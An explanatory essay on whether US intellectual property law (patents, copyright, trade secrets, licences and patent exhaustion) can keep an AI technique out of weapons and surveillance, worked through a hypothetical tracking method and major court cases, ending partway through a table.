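# Can intellectual property law stop military or surveillance use of an AI technique?

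## What it would take for a patent or licence to stop a use

Intellectual property law gives people exclusive rights over inventions, writings and confidential know-how. Owners mostly use those rights to charge for permission or to keep competitors out of a market, but some inventors and AI developers want to use them to keep a technique out of weapons and mass surveillance. A technique here means a way of building, training or running an AI system, rather than a particular program or model that uses it. Calvin and Leung (2020) wrote in *Who owns artificial intelligence*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, that a company with moral objections to autonomous weapons "could certainly" refuse to license its patents to the weapons' manufacturers. They also suggested that developers might pool their patents and license them only to firms that accepted shared ethical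 standards, but warned that a joint refusal to deal can breach antitrust law.

An owner can easily refuse permission for a use, but it is harder to stop someone who goes ahead anyway. Whether the owner can do so depends on which legal tool they have and who the user is.

Suppose a laboratory patents two AI methods. The first is a capability method, a technique that makes an AI system able to do more. It lets a camera system follow an object through hours of video after seeing only a handful of pictures of it. An ecologist could use it to follow an animal, a drone to follow a lorry, and a city's camera network to follow a person. The second is a safety method, a technique that makes an AI system more reliable or easier to oversee. With it, a model hands a decision to a person when it is unsure. A hospital could use it to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, and an army could use it to send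 doubtful targets to an officer. The laboratory offers licences to both methods for medicine, farming and logistics, and wants neither used in weapons or mass surveillance. Patent law treats the two methods alike, even if withholding one is wiser than withholding the other.

### What a patent gives its owner

A patent can cover a method as well as a physical invention. Its claims, the numbered sentences at the end of the document, define exactly what is protected. Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the owner may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention "throughout the United States". According to the USPTO, the American patent office, the right generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, so long as the owner keeps paying maintenance fees. During that time it applies even to people who have no agreement with the owner, so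 an engineer who never read the laboratory's patent and worked out the same tracking method alone still infringes by using it. No other tool has that reach over a method, which is why patents come to mind first for a plan of this kind and why some people have proposed patenting dangerous techniques to hold them back.

However, a patent only gives its owner the right to exclude others and doesn't require anyone to prevent misuse. The USPTO has no jurisdiction over infringement, so the owner has to find the user, sue in federal court and prove the case. The laboratory could ignore an arms maker's infringement for 20 years without breaking any law. It could also sell the patent or lose it to a lender, and the next owner might not object to arms makers using it. Shared ownership is riskier still because, according to the USPTO, any joint owner may license the invention without regard to the others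 unless a contract provides otherwise. A university with even a small share in the tracking method could then license it to a missile company against the laboratory's wishes.

A patent also covers an invention whatever it is used for, so a claim on object tracking covers tracking both geese and demonstrators. The owner can allow one use and not the other by choosing whom to license and on what terms. Owners usually do this with a field-of-use licence, which permits the invention only for stated purposes.

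The U.S. Supreme Court's *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe* (1945) bears closely on whether a patent owner may keep everyone out of a whole field. The case concerned a machine that stemmed, split, peeled and cored pears for canning. Its inventor sought a further patent on the machine without the splitting knife, so that rivals could not copy the rest by leaving the knife out. An appeals court refused him because he had no plan to build that version and wanted the patent only to block others. The Supreme Court reversed. It found no proof that he meant to leave the invention unused, and it restated its settled rule that failure to use an invention does not make a patent invalid. It also noted that Congress had often considered forfeiture or forced licensing for unused patents and had enacted neither.

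That helps the laboratory, but the majority left open whether courts should refuse to stop infringement when the owner doesn't intend to use the invention. Justice Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, wanted to abolish the right to suppress an invention, and cited an 1886 ruling that an owner must either use a patent or let others use it on reasonable terms. The laboratory is in a stronger position than an owner who lets nobody use the invention, since it licenses hospitals and farms, but it does want to suppress use in weapons and surveillance.

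Patenting a technique also discloses it, because the applicant must describe the invention fully enough for others to make and use it. Anyone who reads the patent on object tracking can therefore learn how to use the technique, including those the patent does not bind.

### Copyright, trade secrets and contracts

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the underlying method. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* gives the example of a book about a new system for food processing. Its author can stop people from copying the text and drawings, but not from using the system. The same applies to the laboratory's research paper and code. Like a patent, copyright binds people who have no agreement with the owner, and a court can order an infringer to stop copying or to pay. But a defence contractor who reads the paper and writes new software has copied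 nothing that copyright covers, so copyright helps only against someone who wants the laboratory's own program.

A trade secret, by contrast, can cover the method itself, because the federal trade secrets statute includes "methods, techniques, processes" in its definition (text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it. The law binds people who obtained the secret by theft, bribery or espionage, or who used or disclosed it in breach of a duty of confidence. It also binds people who knew, or had reason to know, that the secret reached them in one of these ways. It does not bind anyone who worked out the method independently or by taking a product apart.

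The remedies against a thief or a disloyal employee are strong. A court can forbid use of the trade secret, award damages for the owner's loss and the taker's gain, and add up to twice that sum if the taker acted wilfully and maliciously. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order property seized before hearing the other side. But the statute suits the laboratory poorly, because publishing the method in a paper or a patent ends the secret. The statute also gives no right to sue over "any otherwise lawful activity" of a federal, state or local government body, and those bodies include many of the armies and police forces whose conduct the laboratory wants to control.

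Contract is the most flexible of the four tools. Two parties can agree on almost any lawful restriction, including a promise never to put a method into a weapon, even if the method can't be patented. But the contract generally binds only those parties. In *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold to consumers for about $150 under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence against him because he had accepted its terms by using the software. The court contrasted contracts with copyright, which it called "a right against the world", and said that somebody who found a copy of the disc in the street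 would not be bound by the licence.

A contractual promise to a laboratory doesn't bind people who never made it, such as a subcontractor's customer or an engineer who downloads the tracking code from a third party's website. When someone who made the promise breaks it, courts usually award money for the loss the breach caused and order performance only where money would be inadequate. A laboratory that never meant to sell to arms makers will struggle to show that it lost money.

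A licence is a permission under a patent or copyright, usually written into a contract. Its wording determines whether a forbidden use is infringement or only a breach of contract.

### An order to stop, or a bill to pay

The main remedies a court can grant for infringement are an injunction, which is an order to stop, and damages for what has already happened. Courts often measure patent damages by a reasonable royalty, the sum that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed for a licence. Either remedy may satisfy an owner who wanted money, but damages alone would not satisfy the laboratory, because they would leave the surveillance system running and pay the laboratory for a licence it would never have granted.

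Until 2006 American appeals judges treated the injunction as the normal result of winning a patent case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a judgment that WIPO also reprints. MercExchange owned a patent on a kind of electronic marketplace and had tried without success to license it to eBay. A jury found that eBay infringed. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that a company willing to license its patents, and not using them itself, would suffer no irreparable harm. The appeals court reversed him under its general rule that an injunction follows infringement in all but exceptional cases. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches, on the ground that creating a right is distinct from providing a remedy for its violation. An owner who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

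- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money and other legal remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order;
- an order would not disserve the public interest.

The Court noted that it had long taken the same approach to copyright.

Part of the judgment favours the laboratory. The justices refused to rule out injunctions for owners who license instead of manufacturing, and named university researchers and self-made inventors as people who might meet the test. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roberts observed how hard it is to protect a right to exclude with money when payment lets an infringer use the invention "against the patentee's wishes", which is almost exactly the laboratory's complaint. Justice Kennedy, however, wrote in his concurrence that damages might well be enough where the invention is a small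 component of a larger product and the owner threatens an injunction merely for leverage in negotiations. The laboratory is not seeking a higher fee, but its tracking method would be a small component of a drone. It also licenses the method freely elsewhere, loses no sales when an arms maker uses it, and would have to persuade a judge that taking equipment away from soldiers or police would not harm the public interest. None of the opinions deals with an owner whose injury is purely moral, so the argument would be new.

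Injunctions have become rarer since the *eBay* judgment. Numerous studies have documented the fall, according to an abstract by Christian Helmers and Brian Love in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital* (2026). The decline seems to be steepest among owners like the laboratory. Senator Cotton's office's *Cotton, Coons Reintroduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Restore Injunctive Relief* cites a study in which requests for permanent injunctions by universities and other owners who license their patents fell by 85%, and grants by 90%. The press release promotes a bill to undo *eBay*, so its choice of study is hardly neutral, but the wider literature also shows a decline. Even an owner who wins a very large verdict may get only money. A jury found that Samsung had infringed Collision Communications' patents and awarded $445 million, but the judge declined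 to block sales of the products. Law360's *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted* reports Collision's appeal.

The bill would create a presumption in favour of an injunction once a court finds infringement. LegiScan's *US SB708* (2025) shows it pending in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

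### The chain of conditions

The laboratory's plan amounts to a claim that intellectual property can stop a use, not just make it more expensive or embarrassing. For that claim to be true, several conditions must all be met.

1. **The technique can be owned.** The laboratory needs a valid patent claim that covers the method itself, and control over any co-owner's power to license it.
2. **The restriction binds everyone who later handles the technique.** A promise from the first customer achieves little if the fifth can ignore it.
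3. **The owner can detect and prove infringement.** A handover method inside a weapon's software may be visible only to the people who operate the weapon.
4. **A court can order the user to stop.** An award of damages does not meet this condition, however large it is.
5. **The state cannot override the right.** Governments write patent law, and they can reserve the use of inventions for themselves.
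6. **The right reaches users abroad.** Patents are national, and a patent from one country gives no ground for an infringement suit in another, as Calvin and Leung point out.

Every condition must hold for a patent to force a given user to stop. Even a flawless patent on object tracking will fail if no court will enjoin the user, or if the laboratory cannot show what the user's software does. The same patent may still work against other users. Even when a condition fails, the patent may deter a cautious company, which may avoid the method rather than risk a lawsuit. Deterrence works best on firms with other methods to choose from.

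Suppose an American drone maker builds the tracking method into its products without permission. If the company sells the drones to a private security firm, the laboratory can sue both of them, and the outcome depends on proof and on the four-part test for an injunction. If the company builds the same drone for the US Army with the government's consent, the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, section 1498 of title 28, gives the laboratory a claim for compensation from the United States but no way to stop the work. A county police force is not part of the federal government, so the laboratory's position there depends on separate rules about states and local authorities. If a foreign army has the drone built in its own country, the American patent does not apply. The laboratory would need a patent from that country and would have to enforce it in the courts there, against the country's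 armed forces.

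## Whether an AI technique can be owned

A laboratory cannot restrict a technique that it does not own, and only a patent binds others who develop the same technique independently. Section 101 of the American patent statute allows patents on new and useful processes and machines, among other things. The Supreme Court has read exceptions into it for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, so that nobody can monopolize a basic tool that everyone needs. Because an AI technique consists mostly of mathematics running on an ordinary computer, anyone accused of infringing a patent on it can argue that the patent covers an abstract idea and is invalid.

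### The test for abstract ideas

Judges apply a two-step test from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court struck down patents on a computerised scheme that used an intermediary to ensure both sides of a financial trade pay. The judge first asks whether the claim as a whole focuses on an abstract idea. A software claim passes if its advance makes the computer itself work better. If it only uses the computer as a tool to carry out an abstract idea, the judge then looks for an "inventive concept", something in the claim that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea. Ordinary computer equipment does not count. A claim that passes must still cover something new and non-obvious.

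In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, ruled for the first time on patent claims that apply established machine learning to new data. Recentive owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes a broadcaster shows in each city. The opinion, reprinted in Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), describes a typical claim, which covers a method that takes in details such as venues and ticket prices, trains a model on past events, produces a schedule designed to meet a chosen goal such as attendance, and updates it when circumstances change.

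The court held the patents invalid. Under the patents, "any suitable machine learning technique" could be used, and Recentive had conceded that it was not claiming the technique itself. The court reasoned that training a model repeatedly and adjusting it to new data are part of all machine learning, so neither was a technical improvement. Working faster than people did not make the method patentable, and neither did limiting the claims to one field.

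The point about fields matters to an owner who objects only to certain uses. If object tracking is too abstract to patent, the laboratory cannot patent just the use it fears, such as tracking a person from an armed drone, by adding the drone to the claim.

Recentive objected that inventing in machine learning often means adapting a known method to a new problem, and that the improvement comes from training rather than from steps an inventor can list. The court left room for patents on improvements to the models themselves. But it also faulted the claims for stating a result without explaining how to reach it (Holland & Knight, *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025. On 16 November 2026, it turned away two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann,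 *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

A July 2026 ruling concerned a technique closer to the tracking method. Dental Monitoring had patented ways of using a neural network to judge, from patients' own photographs, how well their orthodontic aligners fit. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* describes how the Federal Circuit extended *Recentive* to image analysis and held the claims invalid. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, but the court considered that conventional. The patents also listed suitable ready-made networks from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which made it hard to argue that the network was special. The decision does not bind later panels, but its reasoning would apply readily to other image-recognition patents.

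Inventors have won when they claimed a specific mechanism. In *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld patent claims on automatic lip-synchronisation for animated characters. The claims set out rules for how a face should change with the sequence and timing of sounds. These rules did more than automate the animators' method, because animators had worked by eye. The claims also left rivals free to use other rule-based methods.

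The patent office has become more willing than the court to accept patents on AI techniques. In September 2025 one of its review panels reversed an appeal board's finding that the claims in a Google DeepMind application were abstract. The application covered a way of training a model on new tasks so that it keeps its ability at earlier ones, and the panel held that this improved the model itself. USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) made the ruling, *Ex parte Desjardins*, binding within the office. The examiners' manual now uses the case as an example and says that a claim must include the steps that produce the improvement.

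The change has had some effect. Borella and DeGroft (2026) found that the appeal board upheld 88.3% of eligibility rejections in the first three quarters of 2025 and 75.4% in the last quarter. Since April 2026, updated guidance has also encouraged applicants to submit separate statements with evidence that specialists would see a technical advance in the invention. But Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, observe that the Federal Circuit still applies *Alice* strictly, and courts don't have to follow the office's view. The laboratory could therefore publish its method to obtain a patent, and a court could invalidate that patent the first time the laboratory sues an arms maker.

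### A sample claim

The laboratory would like a claim that covers every way of doing what its tracking method does:

> A method of tracking an object in video, comprising: receiving up to ten images of the object; training a neural network on the images to recognise the object; and using the trained network to locate the object in each frame of the video.

Almost any rival who used a neural network to track objects from a few images would infringe this claim, but the claim would probably fail in court. It applies an unspecified network to a particular kind of data, as Dental Monitoring's claims did. Learning from ten images instead of thousands is impressive, but the claim doesn't explain how the network does it.

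Suppose that the laboratory's real advance is a way of managing what the tracker remembers. A narrower claim might read:

> A computer-implemented method of tracking an object in video, comprising:
>
> (a) receiving no more than ten reference images of the object;
>
> (b) converting each image into a list of numbers with a trained encoder network, and storing the lists in a memory of fixed size;
>
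> (c) comparing each frame of the video with the stored lists to find the object, and calculating a confidence score;
>
> (d) when the score exceeds a threshold, adding a list made from that frame to the memory and deleting the stored list that most resembles the others; and
>
> (e) leaving the encoder network unchanged throughout.

As an animal turns or the light fades, the memory gains new views of it and loses near-duplicates, so the system can follow the animal for hours without retraining or more storage. The claim contains the steps that produce this benefit. If the rest of the patent explained the benefit, an examiner following *Desjardins* would probably find the claim eligible. The claim would also have a better chance in court, although a judge could still decide that it only covers collecting and comparing information. Novelty might be the harder test, because engineers have long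 built trackers that refresh their reference images. The DeepMind claims got past the eligibility objection but still faced a rejection for obviousness.

The detail that makes the second claim safer also makes it easier to avoid. A method infringes a claim only if it includes every element of the claim or an equivalent. An arms maker's engineers could read the patent to see which steps to change. They could delete the oldest list instead of the most repetitive one, or retrain the encoder slightly on each new view. If they used eleven reference images, a court might treat that as equivalent to ten. But if the laboratory had added the limit of ten to overcome an examiner's objection, the laboratory usually could not argue that eleven was equivalent.

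The laboratory could pay to file further claims on the variations it had thought of. Designing around the patent might also leave rivals with a worse tracker, which would be a serious obstacle for a small firm but much less of one for a defence contractor with its own researchers. The *McRO* patent survived partly because it left other methods open. Courts are therefore least willing to grant the kind of broad control over a technique on which the laboratory's plan depends.

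### Code, weights and secrets

Copyright is not subject to the *Alice* test, but it does not stop others from using a method. American copyright law excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, however an author describes them. Copyright arises automatically, without examination, and usually lasts 95 years from publication for a company's work. If it covered methods, a company could control a technique for that long just by writing it down.

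Copyright in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, is more doubtful than copyright in a program's code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that weights are largely not copyrightable. A court could regard them as purely functional, because a training algorithm produces them from data and they act as the procedure that the model follows. Engineers' creative choices about the data and the design of the model, which a developer might cite in reply, don't obviously make the resulting billions of numbers a work of authorship. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under its model terms, so the question remains open.

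If they are right, a developer that publishes a model with a ban on military use has little or no copyright to license and must rely on contract, which has its own weaknesses. Even a valid copyright would cover only copies of that model's weights, so an army could train its own model by the same method.

A trade secret can cover both the weights and the method as long as other people don't know them. The laboratory could keep the tracking system on its own servers and let customers send in video. But a rival who discovered the method independently could patent it, if it met the usual tests, or publish it and end the secret. Customers can also learn a good deal about a model by using it. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers have reconstructed models by sending them many queries and recording the answers. Someone who copied the tracker this way would not learn how the laboratory trained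 it, but would not need to know that if they only wanted a working tracker.

Secrecy also hinders recruitment. According to Calvin and Leung, Apple's secretive culture made it harder to hire leading machine-learning researchers, who value being able to publish, and the company began sharing its work in 2017. Strict patent-eligibility rules, however, encourage secrecy. Recentive Analytics's petition cited IBM's warning that uncertainty over patents would make IBM rely more on trade secrets and copyright.

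### What the laboratory gives away

Patent law often requires an inventor to disclose a technique before the patent is granted. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants a patent. An applicant can ask for confidentiality until the grant, but only if it doesn't also apply in other countries that publish on a similar timetable. If the office refuses the patent after publishing the application, the laboratory has made its tracking method public without gaining ownership of it. Even if the patent is granted, engineers in countries where the laboratory has no patent can learn the method from it.

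In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. He is often cited as an inventor who sought a patent to keep others from using something dangerous. But the secrecy kept the idea from readers, and an ordinary patent would have disclosed it to them.

A patent can also be enforced only for a limited time. The owner can't sue until the patent office grants it, which can take years. The DeepMind application in USPTO's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) has a filing date of January 2019, and examiners were still rejecting its claims as obvious in September 2025. The 20-year term generally runs from filing, so a long examination shortens the period in which the owner can enforce the patent. Once the term ends, anyone may use the technique, including an army that waited to avoid paying for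 it.

Nobody can patent a method that is already public, but the United States gives inventors one year after their own publication to apply. The European Patent Office ordinarily allows no such grace period, so a conference paper can rule out a European patent on the day it appears. An earlier patent from any country also counts against a later applicant.

This rule affects safety methods most. Researchers usually publish them because they want other developers to adopt them and outside experts to look for flaws. If the laboratory described its handover method in a paper two years ago, it is too late to patent that method. If it hasn't yet disclosed the method, it could file a patent application first and publish the next day. But it could claim only what is new, and researchers were already studying machines that set aside doubtful cases in the 1950s, in work on character recognition. A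 claim on sending uncertain decisions to a person would also look abstract, since junior doctors refer difficult cases to senior colleagues every day. The laboratory would have to claim a particular new way of measuring uncertainty, and an army could use an older one.

Publishing a safety method helps people who want it to spread, because a competitor can then no longer patent the same method and charge for it, though the competitor can still patent an improvement.

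### Refusing patents on surveillance

A state could take the opposite approach and refuse patents on surveillance inventions. Article 27.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, lets countries refuse to patent an invention when they need to prevent its commercial exploitation to protect "ordre public" (roughly, public order and the basic values behind it) or morality. Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to either. Under both texts, a law prohibiting the exploitation isn't enough by itself to justify refusing a patent. American law has no general exclusion of this kind.

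Wernick (2024), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, concludes that these rules would rarely keep surveillance techniques out of the patent system. The European office's guidelines reserve the exception for "rare and extreme cases", and an invention with acceptable uses is not excluded merely because it could also be abused. The tracking method would easily avoid the exception, since an ecologist can use it to follow geese. Even a system made for police work would probably avoid it, because examiners treat public security as part of "ordre public" and makers present such systems as protecting it.

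Wernick sees a stronger case for refusing a patent where an invention deliberately targets an ethnic group, for instance for policing or as part of a weapon. Several Chinese patents on face recognition described distinguishing Uyghurs from other people. After these patents drew publicity, the owner of one amended it and the owners of two others withdrew theirs. Wernick still finds the line hard to draw in such cases, because a system may need to detect features linked to ethnicity to work accurately for everyone.

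Other scholars want a broader exclusion. Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan has proposed asking whether an invention's main use is helpful, and Justine Pila would have patent offices assess risks with government, industry and others. Wernick opposes giving patent offices that task because an examiner sees one application years before anyone builds a product, while a surveillance system combines many inventions, including ordinary cameras and sensors that no one would exclude. She also argues that refusing patents would push developers towards trade secrets and deprive the public of information. Researchers have used Palantir's patents, for example, to study how its surveillance platform combines data. A patent owner can also refuse to license the invention to those who would misuse it. She suggests that patent offices instead alert the authorities that oversee AI to applications that raise concerns.

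Her point about institutional competence is persuasive, but the benefit of disclosure is limited. An applicant can describe a technique in neutral terms and omit any alarming use, and the amended face-recognition patent shows that an applicant may lose little by doing so. Military patents are often secret, as Wernick acknowledges, and a patent does not prove that anybody uses the invention.

A more basic problem with refusing patents to stop surveillance is that a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others, not permission to use the invention. A company whose application is refused may still build the system, and loses only the power to stop competitors from building it too. That might discourage investment by firms that need exclusive rights, but a government that funds development directly can manage without them. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in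 atomic weapons, yet the United States has built tens of thousands of these weapons. A ban on surveillance patents would likewise leave police forces free to use the tracking method, and the laboratory would lose the one right it could have used to stop them.

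## Field-of-use licences and patent exhaustion

Suppose the laboratory obtains the narrower claim on its tracking method and the claim survives in court. The laboratory still has to let farmers and ecologists use the method while keeping it from arms makers, and it will probably rely on other companies to build the equipment. A field-of-use licence would give it strong rights against a manufacturer that went beyond the permitted uses. Its rights against the manufacturer's customers would be much weaker because of patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale of a product ends the patent owner's patent rights in that product.

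### Amplifiers for homes and cinemas

The leading case on these licences, the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Elec. Co.* (1938), concerned amplifiers that worked equally well in home radios and in cinemas. The companies that controlled the patents had granted Western Electric and one other firm exclusive licences for the commercial field, which included cinema sound. They licensed about fifty manufacturers, including the American Transformer Company, for home and amateur radio. Transformer built amplifiers for General Talking Pictures, which leased them out as part of cinema equipment, although both companies knew that Transformer's licence did not extend to cinemas.

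Justice Brandeis, writing for the majority, held that a patent owner may confine a licensee to one field. A sale outside that field had the same effect as a sale by an unlicensed manufacturer. Transformer therefore infringed by making and selling the amplifiers, and General Talking Pictures infringed by buying them and leasing them out, knowing the facts. The Court left in place an injunction against the buyer, which had never signed the licence.

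Under this ruling, if the laboratory licensed a chipmaker to produce tracking chips for farm equipment and the chipmaker knowingly sold some to a missile company, the laboratory could sue both companies for infringement.

Justice Black, dissenting with one colleague, pointed out that the amplifiers were a standard type that suited every field. In his view, the sale infringed only because of what the two companies had in mind. If General Talking Pictures had changed its plans and never put the amplifiers in a cinema, he argued, its earlier intention would surely not have made it an infringer. Relying on what companies had in mind creates a problem of proof. A tracking chip for a missile may be identical to one for a farm drone, so the laboratory would need orders, emails or invoices to show what use the chipmaker sold it for and what the buyer knew.

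Brandeis also declined to decide whether a patent owner can control a product after a licensee has sold it lawfully in the ordinary course of trade. The Supreme Court answered that question in two later cases.

### A method inside a chip

LG Electronics once argued that no sale could exhaust a method patent, because a method can't be handed to a buyer like a physical product. If LG had been right, the laboratory could have avoided exhaustion altogether, since its sample claim covers a method.

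The U.S. Supreme Court's *Quanta Computer, Inc. v. LG Electronics, Inc.* (2008) concerned three LG patents on managing data inside a computer. One covered a method of preventing a computer from fetching an out-of-date copy of its data. LG licensed the patents to Intel, which sold chips to Quanta and other computer manufacturers. Quanta connected the chips to memory and wiring from other suppliers, and the finished computers carried out LG's methods. Intel had warned Quanta in writing that LG's licence did not cover such combinations, and LG sued Quanta for infringement.

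The Court ruled unanimously for Quanta. Justice Thomas wrote that a product can embody a method, and that an authorised sale of that product exhausts the method patent. Otherwise, patent drafters could avoid exhaustion by describing a machine as a series of steps, and customers could infringe by using a complete computer that Intel had sold them with LG's permission.

Intel's chips did not work until Quanta connected them to other parts, so the Court also had to decide when the sale of an unfinished product exhausts a patent. It relied on a 1942 case about glass blanks that opticians ground into patented spectacle lenses. The sale of a product exhausts the patent if its only reasonable and intended use is to practise the patent and it embodies the invention's essential features. Intel's chips met both conditions. They contained everything inventive in LG's patents, and Quanta had added only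 standard parts according to Intel's instructions.

Finally, LG argued that under its contracts Intel, like Transformer, had sold something it had no authority to sell. But LG had given Intel a broad right to "make, use, [or] sell" the chips, and nothing in the licence stopped Intel from selling to customers who would combine them with other companies' parts. Although the licence said that it gave those customers no rights of their own, the Court considered this irrelevant because exhaustion depends on the seller's right to sell, not on any permission granted to the buyer. Intel's duty to warn customers appeared in a separate agreement, and LG had accepted that breaching it would not affect the licence. In any case, Intel had given the warnings.

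The law firm Faegre Drinker (2008) suggested soon afterwards that LG might have won with tighter licence terms. To avoid LG's mistake, the laboratory needs to limit which chips a chipmaker may make and to whom it may sell them. If the licence instead lets the chipmaker "make and sell" tracking chips and adds that nobody may use them in weapons, it restricts the customers but leaves the chipmaker free to sell to anyone.

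### Printer cartridges and the end of conditional sales

For 25 years, American patent owners could also control buyers by attaching restrictions to a sale. In *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart* (1992), the Federal Circuit allowed owners to bring patent infringement suits against anyone who broke those restrictions. The sale had to be validly conditioned, and the restriction had to be within the scope of the patent or otherwise justified, according to the rule quoted in *Patent Defenses*, a guide by the law firm Klarquist. Under that rule, a clear notice forbidding military use might have bound later owners of a tracking chip as well as its first buyer.

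The Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), which WIPO reprints. Lexmark sold toner cartridges for its printers at full price, or at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use each cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. It put a microchip in the discounted cartridges to prevent refilling, but other companies bought the empty cartridges, bypassed the chip, and resold them refilled. Lexmark sued these companies for infringement over the discounted cartridges it had sold in the United States and all the cartridges they imported after it had sold them abroad. Impression Products was the last refiller left in the case.

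The Federal Circuit had ruled for Lexmark on the theory that a sale normally gives the buyer permission to use and resell the product freely, but the seller can withhold part of that permission. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed. He reasoned that people already have the right to use and resell their own property, and a patent adds only a power to stop them. That power ends once the patent owner sells the item, so the patent owner has nothing left to withhold. Lexmark's restrictions might be clear, lawful and enforceable as contracts, but Lexmark could not enforce them through patent law.

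Roberts based the rule on the old common-law principle that sellers should not control goods after selling them. He gave the example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars. If every company that made a part could keep its patent rights after the first sale, the shop would have to investigate thousands of parts before it could safely sell a car. He also cited an estimate that a smartphone might use 250,000 patents.

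The Federal Circuit had worried that this would have an odd result, because an owner could restrict a licensee's sales but not how its own customers used what they bought. Roberts replied that a licence does not transfer goods. It shares the owner's monopoly with another producer, and the owner may share as little of it as it likes. But when the licensee sells a product within the terms of its licence, the law treats the sale as if the owner had made it. Roberts gave the example of a manufacturer licensed to sell computers for non-commercial use, which has every customer sign a promise to use them only that way. A customer who then uses the computer in a business may be in breach of contract but does not infringe the patent.

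The Court reached the same result for sales abroad. Lexmark argued that its American patent had no force in other countries, so a foreign sale could not have compensated it for giving up its American rights. Roberts answered that a patent lets its owner choose a price before selling an item but does not guarantee any particular price. The Court also rejected the government's proposed compromise, which would have let a seller abroad expressly reserve its American rights. Justice Ginsburg dissented only on foreign sales, because patents are national and a foreign sale takes place outside the American system. Midpage's summary of the case lists *Mallinckrodt* as rejected and *Jazz Photo* (2001), the Federal Circuit's earlier ruling on foreign sales, as overruled.

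### What the rule leaves to contract

Taken together, these cases produce a rule with two halves:

- A licensee that makes or sells a product outside its licence infringes the patent, and so does a buyer who knows that the sale is outside the licence.
- A licensee that sells a product within its licence ends the owner's patent rights in that item, whatever the buyer or any later owner does with it.

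The cases leave some doubt about whether a patent owner can sue a buyer who didn't know that the licensee had exceeded its licence. Roberts explained that the owner in *General Talking Pictures* could sue the buyer only because the buyer had taken part in the licensee's infringement, which suggests that an innocent buyer is safe. But he also wrote that a sale the owner has not authorised cannot exhaust its rights, which suggests that even an innocent buyer could be liable, since people can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists. The laboratory could reduce the problem by publishing the limits of its licences and sending them to arms makers. This notice would not restrict lawful sales, but it would make it harder for a buyer in an unlawful sale to claim ignorance of the limits.

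After an authorised sale, the laboratory has to rely on promises. It can require the chipmaker to obtain a signed promise from every customer not to put the chips in weapons, and can make this a limit on the chipmaker's right to sell. A sale without a signature would then be infringement. However, in Roberts's example it was the licensee that could sue a customer who broke such a promise, and a chipmaker may not want to sue its own customers. The laboratory should therefore have each customer make the promise to the laboratory as well. It could also set a sum payable on breach, so that it would not have to prove a financial loss, although American courts will not enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

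The laboratory's terms are much harder to enforce against a second buyer. The first customer can promise to impose the same terms on anyone it sells to, and so can each later buyer. But if one seller forgets, the next owner has promised nothing. The laboratory can claim money from that seller, but the new owner keeps the chips and can use them freely. In many states the laboratory could also sue a buyer who knew of the promise and persuaded the seller to break it, but a company that answers an advertisement for used drones has probably done neither. The patent lawyer Noonan (2017) observed that the *Lexmark* Court left room for a contract claim, "however ineffective". Lexmark had signed contracts with its customers and put a microchip in every discounted cartridge, but other companies still refilled the cartridges.

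### The chip in the farm drone

Suppose the laboratory licenses a chipmaker to make camera chips that carry out the tracking method, and to sell them only to manufacturers of farm drones for use in those drones. The chipmaker sells 10,000 chips to one such manufacturer, which builds drones that follow cattle. A dealer buys some of the drones and resells 500 to an arms maker, which fits them with explosives and loads each with ten pictures of a tank.

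The chipmaker's sale exhausted the laboratory's patent if the chip embodies the method, and it almost certainly does. The chip carries out every step of the sample claim once someone supplies the images and connects a standard lens and battery. It can also record ordinary video, but under *Quanta* only another use for the features that practise the patent would help the laboratory, and the tracking circuits have none. The laboratory therefore has no patent claim against the drone manufacturer, the dealer or the arms maker. It has a contract claim only against anyone who broke a promise to it.

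The result changes with the way the arms maker obtained the chips.

| How the arms maker obtained the chips | Can the laboratory sue it for patent infringement? |
|---|---|
| The chipmaker sold them to it directly, and both knew of the farm-drone limit | Yes, as in *General Talking Pictures* |
| The chipmaker sold them to it directly, but the arms maker did not know of the limit | Unsettled |
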